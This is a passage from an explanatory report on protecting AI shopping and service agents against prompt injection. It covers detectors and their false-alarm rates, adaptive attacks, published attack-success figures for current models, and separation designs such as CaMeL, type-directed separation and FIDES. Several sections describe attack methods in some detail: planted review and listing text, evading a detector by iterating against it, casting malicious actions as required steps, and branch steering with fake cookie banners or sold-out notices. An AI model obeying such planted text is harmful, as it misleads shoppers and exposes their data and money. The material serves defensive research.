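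The fine-tuned detector averaged 96.9% when half the listings were attacked and 81.2% when about one in ten was. It detected every type of attack but missed some attacked listings, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that it detects every attack is true only of attack types. Judging by its scores, it caught nearly all the listings attacked with CORE but only about 85% of those attacked with one gradient method.

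That is still an impressive result for so little training data. But the detector had seen all seven attacks during training, and CORE's text is quite formulaic. The examples that guide its writing model share a similar series of headings. The detector may have learned to recognise this template. If so, a seller could evade it by writing in another style.

### Screening a million listings

Suppose a marketplace has a million listings, of which 100 are poisoned. Its detector catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 2.8% of clean listings, which is about what the fine-tuned detector did with CORE's reasoning text in the balanced test. The marketplace gets

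$$0.028 \times 999{,}900 \approx 28{,}000$$

false alarms, and only about one alarm in 280 is genuine. The detector is no worse than it was in the balanced test, but there are now far more clean listings for it to get wrong:

| Poisoned listings per million | Genuine alarms | False alarms | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 14,000 | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 25,200 | 20% |
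| 1,000 | 1,000 | 27,972 | 96.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 27,997 | 99.6% |

In Yin and colleagues' test with about one attacked listing in ten, the false discovery rate averaged 29%. They attribute the increase to the rarity of attacks, not to the detector flagging listings too readily. Rarity explains most of the increase, but the table suggests that it alone would give a rate of about 20%. Probably either the detector flagged a slightly higher share of clean listings in that test, or fewer than a tenth of the listings were attacked.

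If the marketplace removed everything the detector flagged, it would take down 28,000 honest listings along with 100 poisoned ones. The honest kettle seller who earns $500 a week would lose that much for every week the listing was down. The detector might also flag honest sellers more often when their listings are thorough. A detailed buying guide that a seller pays for, or has an AI write, may resemble CORE's text more than a careless competitor's three bullet points do.

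Having people check the alarms would be fairer. At a minute per alarm, this would take one person about 12 working weeks. A large marketplace can do that once, but sellers edit their listings all the time, and each edit needs another check.

The marketplace could also raise the detector's threshold for flagging an attack, but the detector would then miss more attacks. For half of the alarms to be genuine, it could wrongly flag only 0.01% of clean listings, about 280 times fewer than before. The original Prompt Guard raised no false alarms in these tests, but it did so partly by missing the most effective attacks.

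A second detector could recheck only the flagged listings. If it also wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean text, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, fewer than 800 false alarms would remain. In practice, different detectors often make mistakes on the same listings. A milder response may therefore be better, such as withholding the suspicious sentences from AI agents until someone has reviewed them, but leaving the listing on the site so that an honest seller keeps its human customers.

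### Screening at publication or at reading

A marketplace can screen text when a seller or reviewer submits it, or the company running an agent can screen it just before the model reads it. Screening at submission protects every agent that visits the site. It also leaves time for a slow, careful check, and the marketplace can tell the seller about the decision and hear an appeal. But it doesn't protect agents on other sites, and the marketplace must rescan its whole catalogue whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack.

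Screening text when the agent reads it can be used on any site, and the detector can examine the exact text the extractor passes to the model, including any hidden paragraphs. It can also consider the shopper's request. A sentence about changing a delivery address is more suspicious when the shopper asked only for a comparison of kettles. PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell* reports that Google DeepMind researchers want such scanners to check content before it reaches agents.

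False alarms are a bigger problem at this stage because an agent reads many records for each request. Suppose it reads four listings and 36 reviews, all clean, and the detector has a 2.8% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.972^{40}$, or about 68%. If the agent interrupted the shopper each time, the shopper would soon stop paying attention. If it silently skipped the record, an honest seller could lose sales without learning why.

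For a marketplace, screening at publication is the better starting point because only the marketplace can give sellers a proper appeal. A shopper's agent that browses the open web also needs its own check, because the pages it visits may be unscreened.

### Training a model to resist

Developers train a model to resist planted instructions by giving it many tasks in which a web page or a tool's output contains one. The training rewards the model for completing the user's task and penalises it for following the planted instruction. If this works, the model learns to resist planted instructions in general, including those with wording it has never seen.

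The instruction hierarchy described earlier is training of this kind. As Rijo notes, it gives the model only a preference.

A model can also learn to recognise the training examples without learning how to resist attacks in general, so developers need a steady supply of new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing. OpenAI can use the attacks this system finds to strengthen a model before release. The company built it partly because human testers couldn't keep up and its latest models already had top scores on the commonly used tests.

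### Attackers who adapt

A model can do well on a common test without being secure, because many tests replay a fixed set of old attacks. A real attacker whose text fails can try something else. An adaptive attack imitates this by taking the defence into account and revising the text until it works or the attacker gives up.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get round a model's safety rules. They revised the attack text in a loop much like CORE's, using a gradient method, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a search algorithm or a person, depending on the defence. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero.

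Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents with tools, the standard attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Participants in a contest with over 500 entrants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

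One common technique was to present the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. This helps explain why repeating the task gave so little protection, since the agent treated the malicious action as part of the task. It also fits the pattern in StakeBench, where planted text worked best when it was close to what the shopper wanted.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked defences that train the model on examples of attacks, and none of the 12 withstood the attacks. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A kettle seller has a smaller budget and may have to wait days to see whether an edit has worked, but can practise on a public assistant for little money. The BrowseSafe++ results described earlier show how much practice can matter, since old attacks that rarely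 worked became highly effective once an AI system rewrote them.

Yin and colleagues didn't test their fine-tuned detector against an adaptive attacker. All seven attacks were designed to influence rankings, and none used feedback from the detector. A seller could add the detector's verdict to CORE's loop and keep only drafts that passed. Those drafts would also have to work on the retriever, the reranker and the generator, so some might lose their effect. But the results for the 12 earlier defences suggest that the 97% score would fall considerably.

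A marketplace can at least slow attackers down as they adapt to its filter. If it rejects a listing within seconds and points to the offending sentence, an attacker can use the rejections to improve the next draft. Delaying decisions and limiting rejected edits per account would make this harder, but would also annoy honest sellers trying to fix a listing flagged by mistake.

### How current models perform

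Developers report some of their own tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The results depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan tested strong attacks against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

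If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Repeated attempts did help the attacker a great deal, but the real rate rose more slowly than this, which suggests that the model resisted some attack goals or settings much more reliably than others.

The table shows some later results. A dash means that the press accounts of the system cards give no number of attempts:

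| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |
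| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | – | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection test | – | 4.2% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, from February 2026, come from VentureBeat. A shopping agent that clicks through web pages has more in common with the agent operating a screen than with the coding agent, so the coding result alone would mislead a company deploying one into thinking the model was immune.

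Opus 5 did much better, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, failed 5.5% of the time on the same Gray Swan test. The browser result is the most relevant to shopping. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but that is too few to rule out occasional failures. If attacks actually succeeded 2.3% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none succeed in 129 scenarios.

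OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), reports that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%, according to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks"). Paying customers get Sol and free users get Luna, so free users are somewhat more exposed. Both models scored above 99.7% on OpenAI's separate test of conflicting instructions, which suggests that text from outside sources is the harder problem. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so these are not its latest models.

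An independent comparison gave less reassuring results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, using attacks based on ones its researchers had found. Each case was probably run five times (the setting is listed as "k=5"). Attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%), followed by Gemini 4 Argon (4.3%), GPT-6 Astra (7.6%), and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 (10.0% each). The rate was 15.2% for Meta's Muse Wonder and 91.4% for xAI's older Grok 4.5. Margins of error of 2 to 4 points make the order of the leading models uncertain, but the gap between them and the weakest is far too large to be due to chance.

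Opus 5 had a rate of 0% in Anthropic's browser test and 10% in PromptArmor's. The tests used different tasks and attacks, and neither took place in a shop. Anthropic tested its own software, which may include protections that PromptArmor's setup lacked. PromptArmor also benefits from finding weaknesses because it sells security services, while Anthropic benefits from finding few.

### Will training solve the problem?

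The best argument that model training will solve the problem is the recent rate of progress. Opus 4.5 failed about a third of the time when an attacker had ten attempts, while Opus 5 failed 2% of the time when an attacker had 15. The two tests may not have used the same attacks, but a direct comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, the model before it, shows a large drop in the failure rate.

Automated attackers could help developers continue this trend. A developer can attack its own model millions of times before release, with full access to its internals and far more computing power than a malicious seller has. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were prepared much less thoroughly. People receive facts and instructions in the same stream of words, yet few shoppers would obey a command in a review. Similarly, a model that understands its situation well enough might not need a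 technical barrier between the two.

Training also doesn't have to be perfect to make most attacks pointless. If an attacker needs thousands of attempts to influence a few purchases, buying fake reviews is easier.

Training probably cannot solve the problem completely, because it changes how likely a model is to obey planted text but never makes obedience impossible. Developers can train on only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and an attacker needs just one that the training missed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved. Defenses can also get worse over time: *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.

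Shopping adds another difficulty because the agent has to follow some of the directions it reads. A model that ignored them all would be safe but nearly useless, since it may need to choose a plug type before checkout or enter a code for a discount.

Training will probably make crude commands ineffective against the leading models, and may already have done so in some settings. It is much less likely to stop a patient attacker whose text looks like an ordinary part of the task. Many shops will use cheaper or older models, which can be far easier to fool, judging by PromptArmor's results.

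### One percent of a million

Anthropic has said that even a 1% attack success rate is a significant risk at the scale of a large business, according to PYMNTS. Suppose a million shoppers' agents read the same planted review and 1% of them, about 10,000, follow its instructions. If each buys the attacker's $45 kettle, and the profit is $10 per sale as assumed earlier, the attacker earns about $100,000 from one review.

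That assumes each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing. But many of those agents may run on the same model, and an attack that works on one copy will often work on another. When Caville and colleagues retested edits that had worked once, the edits worked again about 80% of the time. So a 1% average could also mean that one planted text in 100 works on almost every agent and the other 99 work on none.

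In that case, most planted reviews would fail, but an attacker could test different versions privately before posting one. With 100 independent versions, the chance of finding at least one that works is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 300 it is 95%. The attacker could then post a version that works and fool most of the million agents, not just 10,000. Either outcome is compatible with the same benchmark score, so a low average success rate offers less protection against an adaptive attacker than it seems to.

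Adding a detector that stopped 90% of attacks would cut the number of victims from 10,000 to 1,000, if the model still followed 1% of the attacks that got through. That rate could be higher, because attacks that read like an honest customer's opinion are hard for both the detector and the model to recognise.

Keeping the number of victims below ten in a million would require an attack success rate under 0.001%. A tester would need about 300,000 independent runs with no successful attacks to show with 95% confidence that a system had reached that level. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

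## Can an agent be designed so that planted text cannot command it?

Training and filters lower the chance that a model obeys planted text. A developer can also use privilege separation, in which the model that reads reviews can't act and a separate model that never sees them takes the actions. This doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it can offer guarantees that a filter can't. But it makes agents less flexible and does little about false information.

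### From remote login to language models

The idea comes from operating systems. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely, needed special permissions while it dealt with strangers on the network, so a programming error could give an attacker control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split it into two processes. One handles all network traffic with almost no permissions. The second, called the monitor, keeps the permissions and accepts only a short list of requests from the first. If the first process needs a digital signature, the monitor provides one without revealing the secret key.

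An attacker who takes over the first process can only make those requests. The split also protected against flaws that nobody knew about when the researchers introduced it. The interface between the two processes remains open to attack, so it has to be narrow.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a similar split for language models, with three parts:

- The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text.
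- The quarantined model reads untrusted text, but has no tools. The design assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment.
- The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and passes material between the models.

Suppose a shopper asks for a summary of a kettle's reviews. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch them, and the controller stores them under a name such as `VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as `VAR2` and shows to the shopper. The privileged model never receives the text of the reviews. A command planted in them could corrupt the summary but couldn't trigger a purchase.

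Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and worse to use, and one mistake that let text through to the privileged model would undo the protection.

Shopping agents have a more basic problem. A person can read the summary, but when an agent has to choose a kettle, the choice depends on which ones have good reviews, and its privileged model isn't allowed to read them. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a restriction on software repair. Only the quarantined model could read the bug reports, and it could pass nothing on. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed none of the bugs, whereas an undefended agent fixed 61%.

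Willison's one exception is that the quarantined model can pass on an answer from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that it is one of them.

### Turning reviews into numbers

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) developed this exception into a general method. Its quarantined model can send only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can carry a command in the attacker's own words. The method also limits how many values the model can send at once, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

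In their shopping agent, a reading model gives each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is to the product. The acting model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews, which indicates when the sample is small.

They tested the agent in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million real products. WebShop has no reviews, so GPT-4o wrote some. For each of 500 shopping requests, the researchers added an attack to one review of the product that the agent was supposed to buy. The planted text posed as a safety alert, claimed that the product was banned and told the agent to leave the page. GPT-4o chose the actions for both agents, and an outcome counted only if it occurred in at least three of five runs:

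| | Undefended agent | Type-directed separation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests fully satisfied, without an attack | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Attack success rate | 31.7% | 0% |

The attack success rate covers only products that the agent chose when nobody attacked it.

The drop to zero is expected, since the planted text never reached the acting model. The evidence that the defence does not reduce performance is weaker. Both agents failed more than three-quarters of the requests, and their results differed by three requests out of 500. WebShop also grades a purchase mainly on whether it has the requested attributes and price, not on whether its reviews are good. An agent that ignored the reviews might have done just as well, so the test is a poor measure of how much useful information is lost when a review becomes two numbers. For example, a review that praises a quiet kettle but complains about its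 lid might score 6 for support, which is of little use to a shopper who cares only about noise.

In a calendar assistant, where the acting model needed only a list of possible meeting times, the method cut attack success from 63% to zero, and the assistant scheduled about as many meetings as before. In software repair with GPT-5.2, attack success fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. Separation seems to reduce performance more when the agent needs details from the wording than when a few numbers or choices are enough.

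### One hostile review, or five

Suppose the $45 kettle has nine reviews, with support scores of 0, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9, and the 0 comes from a hostile reviewer. That review lowers the mean from 8.1 to 7.2 but leaves the median at 8. If five of the nine reviews were hostile, however, they would set the median.

A seller who only wants a small advantage needs fewer. This table shows the median after someone adds planted reviews to the eight honest ones:

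| Planted reviews added | Median if they all score 0 | Median if they all score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 |

Three glowing fake reviews raise the kettle's rating from 8 to 9. That could win the sale, because many of the models in the ABxLab tests strongly preferred a product with even a slightly higher rating. The fake reviews also increase the review count, which makes the rating look more reliable.

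Type-directed separation therefore removes the command but doesn't stop fake reviews. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent deception. The reading model scores each review separately. If it read all nine together, a command in one could change the scores of the other eight.

### The seller's description

The shopping agent also has a gap, because its acting model reads the seller's description as free text, along with the review scores and the rest of the product page. Jacob and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a reviewer, so they didn't test a planted description, and the 0% figure doesn't cover one.

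A seller could therefore write a command in its own listing, and the acting model would read it as an undefended agent would. On a marketplace where several sellers share a page, a rival might be able to do the same. This omission is serious for a shopping agent because sellers have the most to gain, and the strongest attacks in the pipeline tests described earlier were edits to listings.

The natural fix is to send the description through the reading model too, which could fill in a form with the kettle's capacity in litres, its noise level in decibels and a plug type from a fixed list. Titles on the search page would need the same treatment, and the acting model could refer to products by number.

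But someone has to decide which questions go on the form. A shopper might want a handle that is comfortable for a person with arthritis, and a standard kettle form probably wouldn't cover that. The agent could write a new form for each request before it reads any listings, but it might still omit something it would think of only after reading one. The form also provides no way to check whether a seller's noise figure is true.

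### Patterns for recommendations and customer service

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out a general rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is only in the results |
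| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading any outside data | Change what goes into a step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model instance reads each record and returns a restricted answer | Change the answer for its own record |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt the text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | Change values that the program uses |
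| Context minimisation | The software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

One of their examples is a product recommender that reads reviews from online shops. In the simplest version, the model reads all the reviews together, so one planted review can change what it recommends. Asking the model to quote the reviews behind each claim helps a little, but the shopper then has to check the quotes, and they don't show why the model rejected other products.

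The safer version uses map-reduce. A model reads each review separately and records whether it fits fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". A later step combines these records and recommends the top products. An attacker can write a review claiming that a product fits every category, but an ordinary favourable review could achieve the same. The malicious review can't affect how the system reads reviews of other products, so a review of one kettle can no longer make the system reject another. The drawback is that someone has to choose the categories, although a model can suggest them.

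For a furniture shop's service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector that matches each message to a list of approved requests. It would refuse some unusual but honest questions. They consider planted text in the chatbot's data a low risk, as long as the chatbot uses internal information and doesn't look up reviews. The assumption that internal information is safe is weak if the chatbot can open order records, because these can contain text written by customers, such as the gift message described earlier. In another example, they treat any database that outsiders can modify as untrusted. They have the agent write code to process the data, so that no model reads the query results.

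### CaMeL and the cost of a fixed plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" type. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside data. A simplified program for the kettle might look like this:

```
kettles = search("kettle", max_price=50)
for k in kettles:
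    k.noise = ask_reader("Noise level in decibels?", k.page)
choice = quietest(kettles)
if shopper_approves(choice):
    buy(choice, quantity=1, address=saved_address)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. Planted text on a product page could make that model report the wrong noise level, and the agent might then choose the wrong kettle. But the text can't add a line to the program, so it can't make the agent order three kettles or send one to a different address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such designs, likewise concludes that planted text can't add a tool call. CaMeL also labels each value with its origin and checks those labels before it uses a tool.

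Two research groups have measured how many tasks CaMeL completes on AgentDojo, whose tasks involve banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Hu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, used GPT-4o mini. Each group also tested a design of its own:

| Tested by | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
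| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| | CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| | AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about half as many tasks. In the test by Wen and colleagues, it also used about seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

These figures may overstate the loss. Both groups were promoting a competing design. Hu and colleagues let CaMeL retry a failed plan only three times instead of the usual ten, and they put the loss in the original paper at about 35%, which is still large. Both groups used fairly small models, and stronger ones would probably write better plans.

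The two newer designs recover the lost tasks by letting more information through. In AgentSys, separate worker models read the outside data and return only values in a set format. In Twin Agent, the reading model sends the acting model a short hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. Neither design guarantees protection. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against AgentSys from 0.8% to 2.1%, and an attack designed for Twin Agent succeeded in 4.7% of software-repair tasks.

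Twin Agent assumes that it is hard to override a current model's instructions in so few characters. That is plausible when the attacker wants the agent to delete a file, but less so in a shop, where a false hint that a certain kettle is the quietest would easily fit and would look like the kind of information the acting model needs.

A further test suggests that dividing the work between separate agents protects better than requiring a structured summary. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, collected 649 planted emails that had fooled a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Only two still worked when one agent read email and another sent it, compared with 92 when a single agent had to write a structured summary. None worked when the two measures were combined.

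Even then, 64% of the summaries passed between the agents contained planted content. The acting agent received it but didn't follow it, so part of the protection still depended on the model's behaviour. Cheng and Tsao, who work for a security company, didn't test attacks designed to survive the summary.

### Plans with branches

A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that clicks through ordinary web pages, because the planner can't know in advance what each page will show. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model plan for many possibilities. Their plans for everyday computer tasks had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. A quarantined model answers questions about the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answer determines which branch the agent follows. The best version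 kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence.

Branches in the plan make a new attack possible, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". The attacker falsifies what the agent sees so that it follows a branch that suits the attacker, without adding a step to the plan. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's site.

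In the kettle example, the plan might be to buy a similar kettle if the first choice is sold out. A false "sold out" notice would then change the purchase, even though it contains no instruction to the agent.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested these attacks on 101 tasks. The attacker could control material such as advertisements, reviews and marketplace listings. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain two-model agent and 94.4% of the time against an ordinary one. Separating the models without adding other defences would therefore give little protection against this kind of attack.

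Their system, COBRA, reduced the rate to zero. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, COBRA decides which websites each branch may contact. If COBRA has an approved description of a site, it also decides at this stage which operations and values the branch may use there. Ordinary software then checks every request that leaves the browser. When there was no attack, COBRA kept 97% of the plain two-model agent's performance.

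Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point, so the zero doesn't cover attacks that stayed within them. If the shopper allows any kettle under $50 from a certain shop, COBRA can block a new delivery address or a payment to another site, but the attacker's $45 kettle from that shop is within the limits.

### What Chrome does

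The agent in Google's Chrome browser borrows from these designs without fully separating the models. According to Google, the model that plans the agent's actions still reads page content, which makes it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each planned action. Google Cloud says the critic receives only a description of the action, not the page, and can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task.

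This is almost the reverse of Willison's design, since the model that reads untrusted text also proposes the actions. The advantage is that the agent can respond to whatever it finds on a page. The critic should be good at catching an action unrelated to the task, such as changing the email address on an account during a search for kettles. It is less likely to detect that the agent has chosen the wrong kettle, because the user asked to buy one. That limitation is significant because, according to SecurityWeek, Google lists reviews among the routes for planted instructions.

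Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent that visits both can carry information between them. Restricting the agent to relevant sites addresses this separate weakness. The security company Trail of Bits argues in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that browsers with agents need clear boundaries between the user's conversation, the model's servers, each website and the rest of the internet.

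### Limiting what the agent can do

Developers can also limit the damage from an agent that has already been fooled. These limits work best when ordinary software enforces them, because planted text can't make a payment system ignore a rule.

The strictest option is a read-only agent, which can search and compare but can't buy, post or change an account. This rules out most harms in the StakeBench shop, but not bad recommendations. However, reading can still send data out if the agent can choose which web addresses to open; the ForcedLeak attack did this with an image. Willison therefore recommends that a model exposed to untrusted text have no way to create outside links or images if it might also see private data.

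A spending cap limits the loss from an agent that can buy, but the size of that loss depends on how the cap is defined. A cap of $50 per order would let a fooled agent buy three $45 kettles in three orders, $135 in total, while a cap of $50 per week would stop it after the first. Neither would stop the agent from buying one bad kettle, or the overpriced T-shirt in the AgentLAB example. No published test seems to measure how much spending caps reduce losses from planted text.

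Planted text can also influence a signed payment mandate, so *Whispers of Wealth* recommends a check outside the model's reasoning before sensitive actions. For a refund, the check could require that the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel.

The most valuable limit for a merchant's service agent is probably on which database records it can access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more access than the user it is serving, and preventing it from opening another customer's data during the session. The shop's software can enforce this by adding the logged-in customer's ID to every query, where the model can't change it. A command hidden in a gift message could then expose or alter only the logged-in customer's records.

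This would have prevented the theft in the Supabase demonstration, where the assistant's role bypassed the database's per-user limits. It is harder to apply to an agent for sales staff, who may need to see thousands of customers. A merchant could still restrict such an agent to the record the employee has open and require a separate request to search the rest.

### Asking the shopper first

An agent can also ask for approval before it acts. Chrome's agent does this for purchases, according to *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features*. Approval is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as sending a parcel to a new address.

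Human approval becomes less useful the more often the agent asks for it. Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

A confirmation screen can be unreliable if the agent writes its summary, because planted text may already have misled the agent. The summary could say "one quiet kettle, $45" and leave out a changed address or an added gift card. Even a complete summary would repeat a false noise level if the agent had accepted it as true.

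A safer screen would take the product, seller, quantity, address and total from the shop's checkout without passing them through the model, and highlight anything that differs from the shopper's usual details. The shopper could then spot a strange address or an extra gift card, but not a kettle that the agent chose because of fake reviews. To catch that, the shopper would need to check the alternatives and the evidence behind the choice, which is much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

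## Does it help to know who wrote the data?

Suppose the seller of the $45 kettle lists its noise level as 55 decibels, and the marketplace records the figure's provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and through which channel it arrived. Ideally, a shopper's agent could confirm that the seller wrote the figure, that nobody has altered it since, and that it is true.

A digital signature can help show who wrote a figure and whether it has been altered. The seller signs the figure with a secret key, and anyone can check that the figure and the signature still match. But the check only identifies the key, so a thief who takes over the seller's systems can sign as the seller. A signature also can't show whether the seller's figure for the kettle's noise is correct. A genuine source can also send unwelcome text, as Alibaba Cloud did over a connection with a valid certificate.

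Knowing who wrote the data is still useful. Software can prevent text from strangers from controlling certain actions, and a marketplace can punish a seller for a false claim that the seller can't deny making.

### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (who may read it). The labels stay with the data when it is copied or summarised. Ordinary software keeps track of them, so planted text can't change them.

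When the agent combines data, the result takes the less trusted label:

$$\text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted} = \text{untrusted}.$$

A summary of nine honest reviews and a hostile one is therefore untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, and combining two items merges their lists. If an agent saved a summary of a customer's ticket under the company's name, the label would still list the customer as a possible author.

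Before the agent uses a tool, the software checks the labels against a policy. An action with real consequences, such as a payment, needs trusted inputs, and private data can go only to people allowed to read it.

If the model that plans the agent's actions read a single review, everything it decided afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES therefore adopts the two-model pattern and keeps untrusted text in hidden variables. The planning model can read one of these variables if necessary, but after that it can't take most consequential actions.

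### A review and a delivery address

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to summarise a kettle's reviews and then order the kettle to their home. One review claims that the shop has changed its delivery system and that orders must go to a different address. With FIDES, the agent could proceed like this:

1. The software marks the shopper's request and the address saved in their account as trusted.
2. The agent fetches the reviews, and the software marks them as untrusted and hides them from the planning model.
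3. The reading model writes a summary, which is also untrusted. The agent can show it to the shopper, because the policy doesn't count this as a consequential action.
4. The agent places the order. The policy requires a trusted address, so the saved one passes and the one from the review fails.

Costa and colleagues apply the same distinction to messages. The recipient must come from a trusted source, but the message text can draw on a web search.

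The summary may still be wrong, because the hostile review could cause the model that reads it to leave out complaints. Costa and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. But an altered summary may be all an attacker needs to mislead a shopper who wants advice.

Labels help less if the shopper asks the agent to buy whichever of four kettles has the best reviews. The choice of product then depends on untrusted text, so a strict policy would block the purchase. Like type-directed separation, FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. A choice among four kettles carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information, but those two bits determine which seller gets the sale, which may be all a dishonest seller wants.

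### When almost everything is untrusted

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies. That result depends on correct labels, which were easier for the researchers to assign because they knew the benchmark's attacks. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A shop has no such list of attacks, and might trust a gift message because it came from the shop's own database.

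The protection also made the agent less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Type of task | No protection | One model with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

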